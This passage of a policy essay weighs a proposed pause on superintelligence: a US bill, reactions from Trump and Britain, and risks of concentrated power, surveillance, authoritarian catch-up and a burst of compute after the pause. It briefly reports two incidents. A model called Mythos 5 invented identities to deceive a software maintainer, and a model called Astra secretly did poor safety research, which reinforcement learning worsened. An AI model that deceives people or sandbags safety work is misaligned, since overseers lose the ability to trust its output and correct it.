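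One provision of the bill could cover many more systems than its sponsors suggest. Roll Call reports that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a software maintainer in July, so unless the text defines deception narrowly, the ban could cover models already on sale.

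Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Others objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar told reporters that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't answer the objection about what Chinese companies would do in the meantime.

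Cappelletti thought a Republican-controlled Congress was unlikely to pass the bill. Democrats then won both houses in November, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda of the Congress that meets in January. Bills still pending then will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could still veto it.

Trump's tone has changed more than his position. At the United Nations in September he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A treaty that halted training would be hard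 to reconcile with any of these remarks. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, has asked for a much smaller agreement with China, on basic inspections and safety standards. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building, as earlier arms control did, and add the more burdensome restrictions later.

Britain's government wants an international agreement on AI, but not a pause. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). None of these is a limit on how capable AI may become. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come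 before a dedicated British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That makes Sobel's superintelligence bill even less likely to pass soon.

Voters seem more willing than their governments to pause AI. Most Americans in a poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree it is safe. But the institute is a campaign group, and the statement respondents agreed with didn't mention anything people would have to give up. In the midterm campaign, candidates of both parties talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A politician could reasonably conclude that the public would accept a pause on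 superintelligence but wouldn't punish anyone for failing to deliver it.

### Concentrated power and surveillance

A pause could stop superintelligence and still do serious harm. Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. He thinks the problem is manageable within one country, because a regulator can approve or forbid AI models without controlling any itself, just as the FAA certifies aircraft without building them. But no neutral regulator stands above countries, so governments might merge all advanced AI development into a single project, or one country might use AI to gain military supremacy and impose the rules on everyone else. Either would create the kind of power that Forethought fears a small group could use to seize a state.

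Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give everyone time to prevent that. This is a strong reply to people who would leave AI companies unregulated, but a weaker one to people who favour national licensing, which would restrain those companies without creating a new world authority. The draft treaty also does little to limit the power it creates. It has no end date, and the executive council can amend it without the consent of the other members. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, transparency requirements and several independent bodies instead of one, any of which the drafters could add.

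Enforcing the research ban means watching people, because a small group can make progress on a whiteboard. Monitoring chips is less intrusive, since it means inspecting buildings and few private citizens own half a million dollars' worth of AI hardware. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing secret AI research would be "extremely scary in itself", much more so than inspecting chips. Scher and colleagues would use interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, which are milder but also less likely to catch a small team. Governments could avoid most of this intrusion by not policing research, but the limits on compute would then lose their effect in a few years.

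### Losing ground to authoritarian states

A pause could also let authoritarian states catch up with democracies, either because democracies regulate themselves and others don't, or because an agreement gives the countries that are behind time to close the gap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of America's technological lead as one of the treaty's drawbacks. Carlsmith criticises other advocates for refusing to admit the trade-off. He thinks permanent rule by a dictatorship armed with superintelligence would also be a catastrophe, though he doesn't try to settle how it compares with extinction.

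An agreement could try to hold every country at its current level of AI. Export controls on chips would help, because a country that can't buy or make good chips catches up more slowly. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply, use AI to achieve military superiority, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Carlsmith notes that such a coalition could also enforce safety rules. Amodei's plan would protect the democracies' lead, but they would have to race first, and it relies on the military dominance that makes Carlsmith worry about concentrated power.

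The lost ground matters less when the risk of extinction is higher. In the stag hunt above, a government should accept a shared world in place of one it leads if it values the shared world more than about 56% as much (0.5/0.9). If it put the risk of rushing alone at 20% instead of 50%, that threshold would rise to about 89% (0.8/0.9). Who is ahead should therefore matter much more to someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved than to someone who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone.

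### A burst of progress when the pause ends

Holden Karnofsky warns in *We're Not Ready* about a pause that bans large training runs but allows better algorithms and more hardware. Once the pause ended or developers found a way round it, progress could be much faster than without a pause, and the international race could be more intense. He also worries that loopholes would favour the least cautious developers, since cautious ones would obey the spirit of the rules.

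Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar argument in 2023. She pointed out that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, training a model of a given size would cost one-sixteenth as much after a ten-year pause, and developers could use the whole gain as soon as the pause ended.

The sixteenfold jump in compute after a ten-year pause would equal only about two years of normal growth, because the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year at the time. Better methods are a bigger danger. If research continued at the historical rate of a threefold gain each year, a given amount of compute could do about 59,000 times as much after ten years. Governments could raise the limits in small steps instead of lifting them at once, but that would work only while they still controlled the chips.

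### Would a pause backfire?

Belrose thinks a pause would make disaster more likely even before it ended. Engineers rarely get anything complicated right on the first try, so in her view safety comes from building a system, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. A pause at GPT-4 would have forced researchers to test their ideas on weak models. She cites the years before 2020, when researchers had no general AI systems to study and produced a lot of theory that proved of little use.

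This was a good objection to stopping in 2023, and Amodei makes the same point about the models of that time. It is weaker at the end of 2026, when researchers can study plenty of dangerous behaviour in existing models. It is a stronger objection to MIRI's treaty, which would cap further training of those models at 10^23 FLOP. Some alignment research might need more than that, and would then depend on the treaty's exemptions.

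Belrose was also optimistic that training would remove hidden bad intentions, since the training program has access to every parameter and can adjust whatever produces them. Astra secretly did poor work on safety research, and reinforcement learning made this behavior worse, which is evidence against her view. She could fairly reply that OpenAI found the problem by studying a powerful model, which is the process she wants to protect.

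Her other objections concern the pause governments would actually adopt, rather than the one campaigners imagine. She expects some countries to stay out and attract the least careful researchers. She also expects illegal laboratories to rent computers abroad, companies to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and the question of when to resume to turn into a culture war. Most of this is plausible for a pause by a few Western countries. An agreement between the United States and China that controlled the supply of chips would prevent much of it, because laboratories in countries outside the agreement would struggle to get enough chips to compete.

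Belrose also opposes that kind of pause, because she thinks the world authority needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. This objection applies to a strictly enforced pause, while her other objection, that AI development would escape the restrictions, applies to a weak one. A pause of a few years that relied on inspecting chips and left researchers alone would fall between the two. Development would escape it slowly, and its inspectors would have little reason to watch ordinary people. It would also end before anyone could be sure that alignment was solved, so governments would need to decide in advance what they would do if it wasn't.
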